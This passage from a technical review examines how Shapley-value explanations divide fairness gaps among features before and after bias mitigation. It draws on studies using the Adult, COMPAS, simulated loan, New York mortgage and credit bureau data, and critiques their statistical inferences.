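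The split among the offsetting features is less certain than the offset itself. Relationship overlaps with both marital status and sex, so a network's weight can shift among the three features with little effect on real people's scores. Under marginal removal, their contributions would shift too. The experiment also covered only one network and one correction, and another training run might split the offset differently.

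Mitigation can also spread the contributions to individual predictions over more features. A parity constraint had this effect in the simulated loans of *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, although some dominant interactions remained.

Reducing the gap lowered accuracy on Adult only slightly. With the additive correction and adversarial training, accuracy was 84.7% when the gap was limited to 0.1 and 83.0% when it was limited to 0.005. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Begley and colleagues report the best test accuracy among many trained models for each limit.

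### An attribution of zero with almost the same gap

In another experiment, Begley and colleagues tried to hide the role of sex. They trained the original network for another 200 batches with a penalty on how much its score changed when they switched a person's entry for sex. They followed a technique that Dimanov and colleagues published in 2020 to show that developers can conceal unfairness from explanation methods.

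The contribution of sex correctly fell to zero, because the network no longer responded to that input. But more than 98% of the predictions stayed the same, as did the accuracy, and the gap fell only about 5%, from 0.193 to 0.184. The contributions of marital status and relationship rose enough to offset nearly all of the lost contribution of sex, so the network had replaced sex with proxies for it, as in the earlier constructed examples.

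Begley and colleagues correctly point out that nobody can reduce the sum of the contributions without reducing the gap itself. This offers limited protection, because an auditor can calculate the same total from the scores and group labels without Shapley values. Shapley values add the division of that total among features, and the retraining changed that division.

### Marital status with the opposite sign

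Marital status widened the gap in Begley and colleagues' network but narrowed it in Amri-Jouidel and colleagues' analysis of the same census data, where its contribution was −0.296 in their units. One possible cause is that the two analyses use different value functions. Begley and colleagues keep one trained network and replace the unknown features with random draws, whereas Amri-Jouidel and colleagues train a new classifier for every subset of features.

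This difference alone can reverse an attribution's sign. Suppose a classifier has access to marital status and working hours, but predicts a high income for every married person and ignores hours. It finds 80% of the high-earning men and 70% of the high-earning women. A classifier trained only on working hours would find 70% of the men and 30% of the women.

| Features available | Gap in true positive rates, one fixed model | Gap in true positive rates, retrained models |
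|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Working hours | 0 | 0.40 |
| Marital status | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **Contribution of marital status** | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| **Contribution of working hours** | 0 | 0.20 |

Both answers are correct. The classifier's use of marital status creates its gap of 0.10, but without marital status the developer would rely on hours, which would produce a much larger gap. The fixed model is the right basis for explaining decisions a lender has already made, while retraining suits a developer deciding which data to collect.

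However, retraining cannot fully explain the census results, because Pelegrina and colleagues also trained a model for each subset, and marital status increased their measure of unfairness. Two other differences could matter. Begley and colleagues decompose the gap in average scores for all people, while Amri-Jouidel and colleagues decompose the gap in decisions for high earners only. A feature that favours men in the whole population could favour women among high earners. The 2026 analysis also left out sex and relationship, which overlap with marital status in the earlier network.

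Applying both value functions to the same four-feature classifier would show how much of the reversal comes from each cause. Without that test, the negative sign does not undermine Begley and colleagues' interpretation of their own network.

### Contributions after an equalized-odds correction

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also repeated their analysis on a model mitigated with the correction of Hardt and colleagues. This correction randomly changes some decisions, at rates that depend on the person's group, until the groups' error rates match. The table gives the Shapley contributions to the gap in true positive rates, in units twice the ordinary size.

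| Feature | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.430 | 0.018 |
| Weekly hours | 0.281 | 0.008 |
| Education | 0.067 | 0.001 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | 0.019 |
| Total | 0.482 | 0.047 |

None of the remaining differences is statistically significant. The 95% interval for the total runs from −0.028 to 0.122, so a gap of up to about 0.06 in ordinary units is still compatible with the data.

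Here every contribution almost disappears, whereas in Begley and colleagues' corrected network large contributions offset one another. The value function may again explain the difference. If the researchers corrected the classifier separately for each subset of features, as the results suggest, the gap is close to zero for every subset. All the contributions must then be close to zero, however the final classifier uses its inputs.

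The table also has no entry for the correction, because the correction uses sex to decide whose decisions to change, and sex is not one of the four features that share the total. In Begley and colleagues' analysis, sex was a feature and could receive a negative contribution. The small numbers therefore do not show that this mitigated model avoids compensation.

The results for each group, together with the numbers of high earners in the test data, imply that the true positive rate fell from 0.84 to 0.69 for men and rose from 0.60 to 0.66 for women. If both classifiers were tested on the same data, the corrected one identified about 450 fewer high-earning men and about 30 more high-earning women. More than two thirds of the reduction in the gap came from worse results for men. A table of differences between groups cannot show this, which is a reason to report each group's figures as well.

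### Do feature rankings change?

Most published explanations rank features by importance instead of dividing a gap. Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, studied how mitigation changes such rankings. They used three datasets:

- Records of feverish children aged two or younger, used to predict urinary tract infections from 7 features.
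- The COMPAS data, with 9 features.
- Records of patients with an irregular heartbeat who took blood thinners, used to predict major bleeding from 210 features.

For each dataset, they trained four types of model, then trained mitigated versions using the exponentiated gradient method with an equalized-odds constraint. They measured the gap between Black and other people as the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. With mitigation, the gap fell from 0.29–0.54, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.16 in the infection data, and from 0.31–0.40 to at most 0.07 on COMPAS. In the bleeding data, the gap was at most 0.08 before mitigation.

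They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value and compared the rankings before and after mitigation with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Model | Infections (7 features) | COMPAS (9 features) | Bleeding (210 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
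| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.97, including those for separate rankings for Black and other people. Logistic regression changed little and neural networks changed most. The change sometimes differed between groups. For the random forest in the infection data, the correlation was 0.96 for Black children and 0.86 for other children.

Anderson and Visweswaran then tested each correlation for significance. Their null hypothesis was that the two rankings are unrelated, and when they could not reject it, they concluded that the rankings differed significantly. This inference is mistaken because failing to reject the null hypothesis means only that the data do not rule out unrelated rankings at the chosen significance level. That result is not evidence that mitigation changed the ranking.

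With few features, very similar rankings can fail the test. By the usual approximation, significance at the 0.1% level requires a correlation of about 0.95 with 7 features, 0.90 with 9 features and 0.23 with 210 features. In the infection data, the random forest's correlation of 0.93 means that two pairs of neighbouring features swapped places, and the study classifies this ranking as changed. In the bleeding data, it classifies a ranking with a correlation of 0.76 as stable because that dataset has so many features.

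The correlations are more useful than the significance labels, but they need a baseline. Retraining a neural network from another random starting point can change its rankings even without mitigation. If two unmitigated networks had a correlation of 0.65, the 0.61 after mitigation would be unremarkable. The study does not compare unmitigated networks this way, so it cannot separate the effect of the fairness constraint from the effect of retraining.

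The exponentiated gradient method also complicates the attributions, because it produces a random mixture of models. SHAP values are linear in the model, so the SHAP values of the mixture's average output are the weighted average of the individual models' SHAP values. Anderson and Visweswaran do not state whether they calculated them this way or explained a single model.

The apparent stability in the bleeding data is also hard to interpret, because there was little gap to remove and the constraint may have changed the models very little. Only 2.3% of the 24,468 patients (about 560) had a major bleed, but the published precision, recall and accuracy of the logistic regression imply that about half of the 15,959 test cases were positive. The test data must therefore contain copied or artificial cases. If this put some patients in both the training and test data, it could also explain the near-perfect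 accuracy of the other three models.

Absolute SHAP values also don't show which group a feature favours. In the home-ownership example, adding points for women raises the importance of sex and leaves that of home ownership unchanged. The ranking would show that sex had become important, but not that it offsets home ownership.

### Explaining a model that flags almost nobody

In the infection data, the neural network's recall (the share of infections it found) fell from 0.529 to 0.014 after mitigation. The test data contained 387 children, and the published figures imply that 138 of them had an infection. The original network found 73 of these infections. The mitigated network flagged 5 children, 2 of whom had an infection.

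A model that flags nobody satisfies equalized odds, because its true and false positive rates are zero in every group. This network came close to flagging nobody, and its accuracy of 0.64 was no better than predicting that every child is healthy.

The network's scores still varied from child to child, so SHAP could still rank the features. But nearly all the scores were below the threshold of 0.5, and the differences between them almost never changed a decision. An analyst who explained the decisions instead of the scores would therefore find almost nothing to explain. The correlation of 0.61 is therefore between the explanations of a model that found about half of the infections and one that found almost none. Checking each group's error rates before interpreting any SHAP chart would have exposed the problem.

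Anderson and Visweswaran conclude that only a network that predicts poorly could satisfy the constraint. Their other results make this doubtful, since the three other mitigated models detected between 38% and 57% of the infections with a gap of at most 0.16. The collapse may instead reflect how the network was trained.

Begley and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained adversarial models on Adult from scratch. With the equalized-odds gap limited to 0.01, the best of these models gave everyone the same prediction, with 75.4% accuracy. The additive correction reached 83.5% accuracy at the same limit, probably because it starts from a model that already predicts well. But no corrected model met the stricter limit of 0.005.

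### Using attributions to edit the training data

If attributions identify the sources of a disparity, changing the data they point to should reduce it. Zhu, Bian and You (2025), in *FairSHAP*, test this with a method that edits individual entries in the training data. (A method with almost the same name, FairShap, from Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver (2023), instead calculates Shapley values for training examples and reweights them.)

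FairSHAP does not start from the gap between groups. It measures how much a model's prediction for one person changes with the protected attribute:

$$L(x)=\bigl|f(\check{x},A=0)-f(\check{x},A=1)\bigr|$$

where $\check{x}$ stands for the person's other features. The method then has four steps:

1. It matches each person in the training data with the most similar person in the other group who has the same recorded outcome.
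2. It divides the difference between the two people's values of $L$ among the features.
3. It replaces every feature value that contributes at least 0.05 with the match's value.
4. It repeats the process with the groups reversed and trains a new model on the edited data.

The protected attribute always receives a contribution of zero, because $L$ is computed using both of its values for everyone. FairSHAP can therefore edit only features that interact with the attribute, meaning those that change the attribute's effect on the score. If a model adds 0.20 to every man's score, $L$ is 0.20 for everyone, all contributions are zero and FairSHAP changes nothing, however large the gap is.

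A theorem states that each edit lowers a person's $L$ by the edited feature's contribution, apart from a remainder due to interactions. Zhu and colleagues argue that this remainder is small when the matched people are similar. The proof assumes a smooth model, but the experiments used XGBoost, whose output changes in jumps. The theorem also describes how the original model responds to the edited data, not how the new model trained on that data behaves.

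The experiments are therefore the better evidence. The table gives the gap in favourable decisions, averaged over five splits of the data.

| Dataset and protected attribute | Original model | Attribute deleted | FairSHAP | Training values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.030 | 1.6% |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.155 | 0.108 | 0.133 | 1.1% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.144 | 0.207 | 0.134 | 1.3% |
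| Adult, sex | 0.181 | 0.177 | 0.156 | 0.12% |
| Adult, race | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.085 | 0.14% |
| Census Income KDD, sex | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.03% |
| Default Credit, sex | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.04% |

The gap fell in all seven comparisons, but the reduction was larger than the standard deviation across the five splits only in the two Adult comparisons. Accuracy never fell by more than one percentage point. Deleting sex worked better on COMPAS and Default Credit, but deleting race from COMPAS made the gap considerably larger. Deleting sex from Adult barely changed the gap, much as in Begley and colleagues' retrained network.

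Two further tests show that the attributions matter. On Adult, the gap between men and women was 0.184 after a similar number of random changes, and 0.182 after replacing randomly chosen values with those of matched people. Choosing the values by their Shapley contributions, as FairSHAP does, reduced it to 0.156. FairSHAP also had the smallest gap of the three on the other four datasets, although some of the differences were tiny.

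Other fairness measures did not always improve. On Adult, the difference in true positive rates between men and women fell from 0.074 to 0.039, but the difference in predictive parity rose from 0.028 to 0.047. On COMPAS, the difference in true positive rates between racial groups rose from 0.144 to 0.157.

Lowering $L$ alone does not guarantee a smaller gap. Correlation Remover, a method that adjusts the other features to remove their correlation with the protected attribute, reduced the model's average $L$ for sex to zero on Adult, but the gap was 0.182, slightly higher than in the original model. The bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for the gap allows for this because it also includes a term for how much the other features differ between the groups.

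Methods that target the gap directly reduce it much further. On Adult, the constrained models that Begley and colleagues tested brought the gap to 0.01 or less with about 83% accuracy, while FairSHAP left a gap of 0.156 with 87% accuracy. The two studies used different models and measured the gap differently, so the accuracy figures are only roughly comparable, but the difference in the remaining gap is too large to come from those choices alone.

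## Interaction networks of mitigated loan classifiers

The previous section compares single features before and after mitigation. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers*, a July 2025 paper by Ricardo Inácio and colleagues at the University of Porto, does the same for pairs. The researchers simulate loan applications from two groups, train classifiers with and without mitigation, and draw the feature interactions as networks. After mitigation, influence usually spread from a few dominant features and pairs to many. But each network explains a prediction for only one applicant, so it cannot show why approval rates differ between groups.

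### The simulated loan market

The data come from an agent-based model, a program in which many simulated individuals follow simple rules and affect one another. Each individual belongs to a privileged or a protected group, and the program draws their attributes from ranges set for that group.

| Attribute | Privileged group | Protected group |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 50 to 89 | 30 to 59 |
| Chance of having a job | 0.9 | 0.7 |
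| Chance of having a car | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of having a house | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Wealth alone nearly identifies the group. With equally large groups, the best guess from wealth is right about 88% of the time.

The program computes a trust score from education and wealth, then uses all three to compute financial literacy. Individuals with enough trust can join a peer network, where each has at most three connections. Their trust then moves towards their peers' average, and members sometimes exchange money. Privileged individuals join more often, so the network reinforces the initial differences.

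An applicant gets a loan if their qualification score reaches a threshold. The program then flips 5% of the outcomes at random to imitate measurement errors. Two settings add further bias:

- Bias strength, $\beta$, multiplies privileged applicants' scores by $1+\beta$ and protected applicants' scores by $1-\beta$. At $\beta=0.6$, a privileged applicant's final score is four times that of an otherwise identical protected applicant.
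- Representation is the probability that a new individual belongs to the privileged group.

Inácio and colleagues combined four bias strengths (0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) with four representations (0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8) and ran each of the 16 scenarios for 10,000 time steps. They withheld wealth, credit score, education and trust from the classifiers, but their list of withheld features does not include financial literacy, which the program derives from three of those four features.

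The batch classifier was an XGBoost model trained on all the data at once. The streaming classifier was a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as new data arrive, here in batches of 100. The researchers compared each unmitigated classifier with four alternatives: automatic reweighing, manual weights of 0.5 for privileged and 1.5 for protected applicants, and the exponentiated gradient method with either a demographic parity or an equalized-odds constraint. The table shows how often each came first.

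| Method | Batch: performance | Batch: fairness | Streaming: performance | Streaming: fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Automatic reweighing | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Manual reweighing | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Demographic parity constraint | 0 | 16 | 0 | 15 |
| Equalized-odds constraint | 14 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fairness score combines the gap in approval rates with the gap in true positive rates. The parity constraint directly targets the approval gap, so its success is unsurprising. Ranks also do not show how large the remaining gaps are.

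### What happened to approval rates

The next table shows how the parity constraint affected the batch classifier when the groups were about the same size. Precision is the share of approved applicants whose recorded outcome was also an approval.

| Bias strength | Approval rates before (privileged, protected) | Approval rates after (privileged, protected) | Precision in protected group, before and after |
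|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.630, 0.147 | 0.538, 0.530 | 0.976, 0.296 |
| 0.4 | 0.718, 0.055 | 0.581, 0.658 | 0.636, 0.078 |
| 0.5 | 0.730, 0.064 | 0.592, 0.592 | 0.568, 0.082 |
| 0.6 | 0.718, 0.037 | 0.087, 0.240 | 0.364, 0.161 |

Even with no explicit bias, the original gap was 48 percentage points, because the groups start with different wealth and assets. The constraint almost closed this gap, but mainly by approving protected applicants whose recorded outcome was a refusal. The published rates imply that the test data contained about 580 protected applicants. The original model approved about 85 of them, including only 2 with a recorded refusal. The mitigated model approved about 305, including about 215 with a recorded refusal.

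At a bias strength of 0.6, the constraint reversed the gap. The approval rate fell from 71.8% to 8.7% in the privileged group and rose from 3.7% to 24.0% in the protected group. The constraint still ranked as the fairest method.

Low precision is harder to interpret in the scenarios with explicit bias, because the recorded outcomes include the penalty on protected applicants. If the mitigated model approves someone who would have qualified without the penalty, the approval counts as an error. At a bias strength of 0.6, only about 5% of protected applicants had a recorded approval. The random flips would produce about that many even if nobody in the group qualified, so many of these recorded approvals may be errors in the data.

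The equalized-odds constraint may have ranked first for batch performance because it changed so little. At a bias strength of 0.6 with equal representation, the true positive rates were 0.928 and 0.267 before mitigation and 0.935 and 0.300 after.

Larger gaps remained in the streaming setting. With a representation of 0.8 and no explicit bias, the parity constraint changed the approval rates from 0.689 and 0.325 to 0.604 and 0.462, leaving a gap of 14 points. The remaining gap was 18 points at a bias strength of 0.4 and 22 points at 0.5.

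### Reading the networks

Inácio and colleagues drew their networks for the least and most biased scenarios, before and after applying the parity constraint. Each circle, or node, is a feature, and a larger node means a larger individual contribution. Each line, or edge, shows the interaction between two features, and a thicker edge means a stronger interaction. Red edges show positive interactions and blue edges show negative ones. *HyperSHAP* (2025), which uses the same type of plot to explain the tuning of learning algorithms, notes that the plot may omit interactions below a chosen size. So how dense a network looks can depend on that cut-off.

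In the least biased batch scenario, loan history dominated the original network and was in most of the strong edges. After mitigation, other features and pairs had more influence. In the most biased batch scenario, loan amount and other dominant features lost much of their weight, but the strongest interaction remained. The streaming networks also became more evenly spread, often with edges between almost all pairs of features. Blue edges, which the researchers call redundant, mostly stayed the same and sometimes became stronger.

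The spread of influence may not be an effect of the fairness constraint, because the type of model also changed in the streaming comparison. The exponentiated gradient method does not work with a Hoeffding tree, so the researchers used an adapted XGBoost model for the mitigated version. A model that adds up many trees can easily contain more interactions than a single tree.

Mixing models can have a similar effect in both settings, because the exponentiated gradient method produces a weighted mixture. If three models each rely on a different pair of features, their average contains all three interactions, each at a third of its original strength, even if none had a fairness constraint. An unconstrained mixture of XGBoost models would be a better baseline.

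The researchers' explanation for the surviving interaction is also doubtful. They suggest that the method could not weaken it without reducing performance below an acceptable level. But exponentiated gradient limits the gap and sets no limit on the loss of accuracy. In the batch scenario where the gap reversed, accuracy for the privileged group fell from 0.896 to 0.366. A strong interaction may instead survive because it contributes little to the gap, or because something else offsets its contribution.

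Inácio and colleagues say the blue edges stayed because redundant interactions have little effect on fairness, but this is not true in general. In the earlier two-feature example, the features always match for orange applicants and never match for blue ones. If the bank instead approves anyone with at least one of the two features, it approves half of the orange applicants and every blue one. The interaction is −0.25 for each orange applicant and 0.25 for each blue applicant, and this difference accounts for the whole gap of −0.5.

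### The same network with and without a gap

The main limitation is that each network explains one randomly chosen applicant. Inácio and colleagues write that the patterns hold in most cases, but they give no counts. Even a perfectly typical applicant would not reveal the source of a gap between groups, because two populations can have different approval rates under the same approval rule.

A bank approves applicants only if $x_1=x_2=1$. Two populations each contain equally many orange and blue applicants. In the first, the features match for every orange applicant and for no blue applicant, as before. In the second, each feature is an independent coin flip in both groups, so the groups have identical feature distributions.

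| | Interaction for this applicant | First population (orange, blue) | Second population (orange, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with $x_1=1$, $x_2=1$ | 0.25 | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Share with $x_1=0$, $x_2=0$ | 0.25 | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Share with $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ | −0.25 | 0, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Share with $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ | −0.25 | 0, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Approval rate | | 0.50, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
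| Average interaction | | 0.25, −0.25 | 0, 0 |
| **Interaction part of the gap** | | **0.50** | **0** |

An approved applicant has the same network in both populations, with a Shapley value of 0.375 for each feature and an interaction of 0.25. The background data are also the same, because the four feature combinations are equally common when the groups are pooled. But the gap between the groups is 0.50 in the first population, all due to the interaction, and zero in the second.

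Explaining more applicants does not solve the problem if the analyst averages only the size of the interactions, ignoring their signs, because that average is 0.25 for both groups in both populations. Muschalik and colleagues' *shapiq* package can combine many predictions into a chart of overall interaction importance, but explaining the gap requires signed averages for each group.

The same distinction applies after mitigation, in that a network can have a strong edge even when the gap is zero. Suppose the bank in the first population replaces $x_2$ with a third feature, $x_3$, a coin flip unrelated to group or to the other features. It now approves a quarter of each group. Every applicant's network still has an interaction of 0.25 or −0.25, now between $x_1$ and $x_3$, but it averages zero in both groups.

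Spreading influence more evenly doesn't necessarily reduce a gap either. If a score depends on one proxy, a developer can replace that proxy with the average of ten identical copies. Under marginal removal, ten small nodes then replace one large one, but everyone's score and the gap stay the same.

### Calculating the interaction part of a change

An audit of a mitigated model would need to compare the groups' average interactions before and after mitigation. The earlier formula for the interaction part of a gap, $\Gamma_{ij}$, makes this possible:

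1. Choose one set of test applicants and one set of background data, and use both for the original and the mitigated model. Fix the removal rule and the interaction index as well.
2. Explain the decision at the threshold the lender actually uses. For a random mixture of models $f_m$ with weights $w_m$, explain the probability of approval:

$$D(x)=\sum_m w_m\,\mathbf 1[f_m(x)\ge t]$$

3. Calculate the interaction $I_{ij}(x)$ for every applicant and pair of features, and average it within each group, keeping the signs.
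4. Subtract one group's average from the other's to get $\Gamma_{ij}$ for each model. With an index whose parts sum to the total, check that the main effects and interactions add up to the gap in approval rates.
5. Subtract the original model's result from the mitigated model's:

$$\Delta_{ij}=\Gamma_{ij}^{\text{after}}-\Gamma_{ij}^{\text{before}}$$

6. Estimate the uncertainty of each $\Delta_{ij}$, and report the group averages as well as the differences between them.

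The test applicants should be people whose records the developer did not use for training. Global SHAP scores calculated on training data can exaggerate the importance of uninformative features, particularly those with many distinct values, according to *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026). Interactions could therefore appear to change just because the mitigated model fits the training data more or less closely than the original.

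Using the same background for both groups matters because separate backgrounds could make a mitigated model appear to treat the groups differently when only their features differ. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a function, $x_1+x_2$, that describes outcomes in two populations. The average of $x_1$ is 0 in one population and $\mu$ in the other. Functional ANOVA, a method that splits a function into separate and joint effects, centres the effects on each population's own averages. Comparing the results then attributes a difference of $-\mu$ to the function, even though the function is the same in both populations.

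Step 2 rules out the fast tree algorithms because they explain the sum of the tree outputs, not the decision made by applying a threshold to that sum. Exact calculation is still practical for models with about 10 features.

For the uncertainty in step 6, let $d_{ij}(x)$ be the change in one applicant's interaction after mitigation. If the models and background data are fixed, the standard error is

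$$\operatorname{SE}(\Delta_{ij})=\sqrt{\frac{s_0^2}{n_0}+\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}}$$

where $s_0$ and $s_1$ are the standard deviations of $d_{ij}$ in the two groups, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of test applicants. Using each applicant's own change takes account of the fact that both models explain the same people.

Estimates based on one applicant from each group can be badly wrong. In the second population above, the true interaction part of the gap is zero, but comparing one orange applicant with one blue applicant gives −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The least biased batch scenario has roughly 630 privileged and 580 protected test applicants, which would give the same estimate a 95% margin of error of about 0.03. Inácio and colleagues' simulation therefore produced enough test data for a useful group comparison, although the published networks do not provide one.

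This margin covers only the choice of test applicants. The analyst should also retrain both models several times with different random seeds to measure variation between training runs. Multiple testing is also a concern because ten features form 45 pairs, and about two would appear significant at the 5% level by chance even if mitigation had changed nothing.

The results could then show whether mitigation removed a pair's part of the gap or only offset it through another pair.

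### Later research

No later study appears to have made this calculation for a mitigated model. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, leave the effect of feature interactions on fairness to future work. They measure how a fairness metric changes after retraining the model without a feature or with that feature's values shuffled. To reduce the computation needed to leave features out, they train many small models on random subsets of rows and columns, then compare the models trained without the feature with the full collection. In a simulation with ten features, both scores identified the two correlated with the protected attribute. On the Adult data, the "husband" column harmed fairness between men and women the most.

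Single-feature scores cannot identify a gap that occurs only when two features are used together. In the first population above, retraining without either feature removes the whole gap, so the two effects add up to twice the gap. An analyst would also have to remove both features at once to assign the gap to the pair.

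## Evidence from real loans and human reviewers

Real credit models can use hundreds of overlapping features, and people may misjudge the explanations they are given. Simulations and small public datasets test neither problem. Evidence on these problems comes mainly from a study of mortgage applications, an evaluation of commercial explanation tools on credit bureau data, and experiments in which people review a model's recommendations.

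### Mortgage applications in New York

In *Shapley values and fairness* (2024), Giudici and Neelakantan study 157,269 mortgage applications made in New York in 2017. Every application had passed the initial checks of a government-backed mortgage programme, and lenders then declined about 6% of them. About 8% of the applicants were African American and the rest were white. Agarwal, Muckley and Neelakantan (2023) had applied Shapley values to the same applications.

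Giudici and Neelakantan trained a logistic regression and a random forest to predict refusals. The features were race, gender, income, and the loan's amount, purpose, type and lien status (whether the lender is first in line for repayment). Because refusals were rare, they discarded approved applications at random to balance the data. They then split the applications at the median loan amount and trained new models on each half. For each model, they combined all applicants' Shapley values into one share per feature, with the shares adding up to 100%. The table shows race's share and rank.

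| Model | All loans | Smaller loans | Larger loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 34% (1st of 7) | 13% (2nd of 6) | 43% (1st of 6) |
| Random forest | 3% (7th of 7) | 1% (5th of 6) | 91% (1st of 6) |

Giudici and Neelakantan conclude that the random forest looks fair overall but is biased on larger loans. They call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which an association within subgroups disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined. An invented example with 100 white and 100 Black applicants shows how this can happen.

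| | White applicants refused | Black applicants refused |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller loans | 16 of 80 (20%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Larger loans | 1 of 20 (5%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| All loans | 17 of 100 (17%) | 17 of 100 (17%) |

For each loan size, the lender refuses Black applicants more often. The overall rates are equal because most of the Black applicants want larger loans, which the lender refuses less often.

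The New York results do not fit this pattern. Race and refusal were still associated overall, since the published correlation implies that lenders declined Black applicants about 4 percentage points more often. Instead, race's share changed across three separately trained forests. That share can rise because race matters more or because everything else matters less. If the forest for larger loans gave nearly everyone the same prediction, race could account for 91% of very small differences.

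The shares also have no sign, so they do not show which group a model favours. The paper describes race as explaining 34% of declined loans, but 34% is its share of total importance. The paper does not state whether the researchers took absolute values before averaging. In an additive model, signed SHAP values average to zero over the whole population, so shares computed from those averages would be mostly noise.

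Giudici and Neelakantan compared smaller and larger loans by correlating the two feature rankings. The correlation was −0.08 for logistic regression and 0.02 for the random forest, and neither was significant. They took the first result as proof of a significant difference between the loan sizes and the second as proof of no difference. Neither conclusion follows from a nonsignificant correlation. With only six features, the correlation can be nonsignificant even when the rankings are similar, as in Anderson and Visweswaran's study.

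The models also had no credit scores or debt-to-income ratios. If these differed between Black and white applicants, the analysis could have attributed their effects to race. A more direct analysis would compare refusal rates by race within each loan size, then divide each gap among the features, as in Begley and colleagues' method for conditional demographic parity.

### Can tools find the features behind a disparity?

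FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, worked with researchers at Stanford's business school on a much larger evaluation. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested tools from seven companies as well as open-source tools, including SHAP. They trained four models to predict credit card defaults from credit bureau records. Two were simple models with few features, and the other two, an XGBoost model and a neural network, used 652. Some companies also supplied their own models.

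The records did not include race, so the researchers inferred it from names and locations. They compared Black and Hispanic applicants (the minority group) with non-Hispanic white applicants. The XGBoost model approved minority applicants at 73% of the white rate, and the neural network approved them at 81%. These disparities are probably larger than those of models in commercial use, which lenders review and revise before launch.

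Each participant listed the ten features that contributed most to the disparity. The submissions fell into three groups:

- Six used SHAP values together with information about how features differ between the groups. Two of them used Lundberg's difference in average SHAP values.
- Two used other measures of importance. One was LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, and the other was permutation importance, which measures the effect of shuffling a feature's values.
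- Three used no measure of importance. Two of these altered or dropped one feature at a time, and one looked for features that predict a person's group, whether or not the credit model relies on them.

Nobody knew the true sources of the disparity, so the researchers compared the listed features with randomly chosen ones. In the first test, they resampled white applicants until a listed feature had roughly the same distribution in both groups. They then measured how much the ratio of approval rates rose.

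| Type of tool | Beat random features, one feature matched | Beat random features, three matched | Average rise in ratio, one and three matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 98% | 83% | 0.17, 0.28 |
| Other importance measures | 88% | 94% | 0.17, 0.30 |
| No importance measure | 19% | 38% | 0.06, 0.18 |

Tools that accounted for a feature's importance to the model did much better than those that did not, but using SHAP made little difference. The advantage of listed features over random ones was clearer in the complex models. For XGBoost, matching one listed feature raised the ratio by an average of 0.12, compared with 0.04 for a random feature. For the simple neural network, the figures were 0.16 and 0.14.

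Matching the groups on one feature also changes the features correlated with it. For instance, if the groups are matched on number of bankruptcies, their records of missed payments will probably become more alike too. A feature the model ignores could therefore pass the test because it is correlated with one the model uses.

The second test changed only the ten listed features, in a direction that should have favoured minority applicants. In the XGBoost model, the difference in average predicted risk fell from 0.57 to 0.51 standard deviations, while changing ten random features left it at 0.57. This small effect suggests that the disparity was spread across many related features.

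The results for approvals were worse. With a cut-off at a 10% risk of default, changing the listed features lowered the XGBoost model's approval ratio from 0.63 to 0.51 on average, widening the disparity. Only 4% of submissions improved the ratio. For the complex neural network, the average ratio fell from 0.67 to 0.60, and 14% of submissions improved it. Blattner and colleagues point out that in a complex model, the same change to a feature can lower the predicted risk for some people and raise it for others. The tests therefore support using these tools to find features associated with a disparity, but not to predict how changing one feature will affect decisions.

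The lists often differed as well. On the complex models, two SHAP-based submissions shared an average of 2.1 of their ten features, while the tools that performed best in the tests shared 5.7. Grouping similar features, such as different measures of late payment, raised the second figure to 6.8. Such groups may be a better basis for a fairness review than individual features, because a complex model can spread one kind of information over many inputs.

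### Does acting on the explanations reduce the disparity?

The companies also recommended changes meant to make the models less discriminatory while keeping them accurate. Two suggested removing features that their tools had linked to the disparity. For the XGBoost model, one of these proposals reduced the disparity but made the model much less accurate, and the other reduced accuracy without reducing the disparity. A third company's proposal to reweight the training data had almost no effect, possibly because it used only four different weights.

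Three automated methods worked better. Two included a fairness measure in training, and one of these also used adversarial training. The third searched many combinations of features and model settings without using race. A separate team could then choose among the resulting models.

With a cut-off at a 20% risk of default, the original XGBoost models approved about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of white applicants. The fairest models from the three automated methods raised minority approvals by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and white approvals by 2, 0 and 8 points, respectively. The ratio of minority to white approval rates rose from about 0.72 to between 0.83 and 0.88. The rate of mistaken approvals among minority applicants also rose, by 7 to 16 points.

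The improvements carried over to a second dataset with a higher proportion of minority applicants. When the researchers withheld race from that dataset, two automated methods could still find fairer models. At the same level of fairness, AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks applicants by risk) fell by 1 to 2 percentage points more than when race was available.

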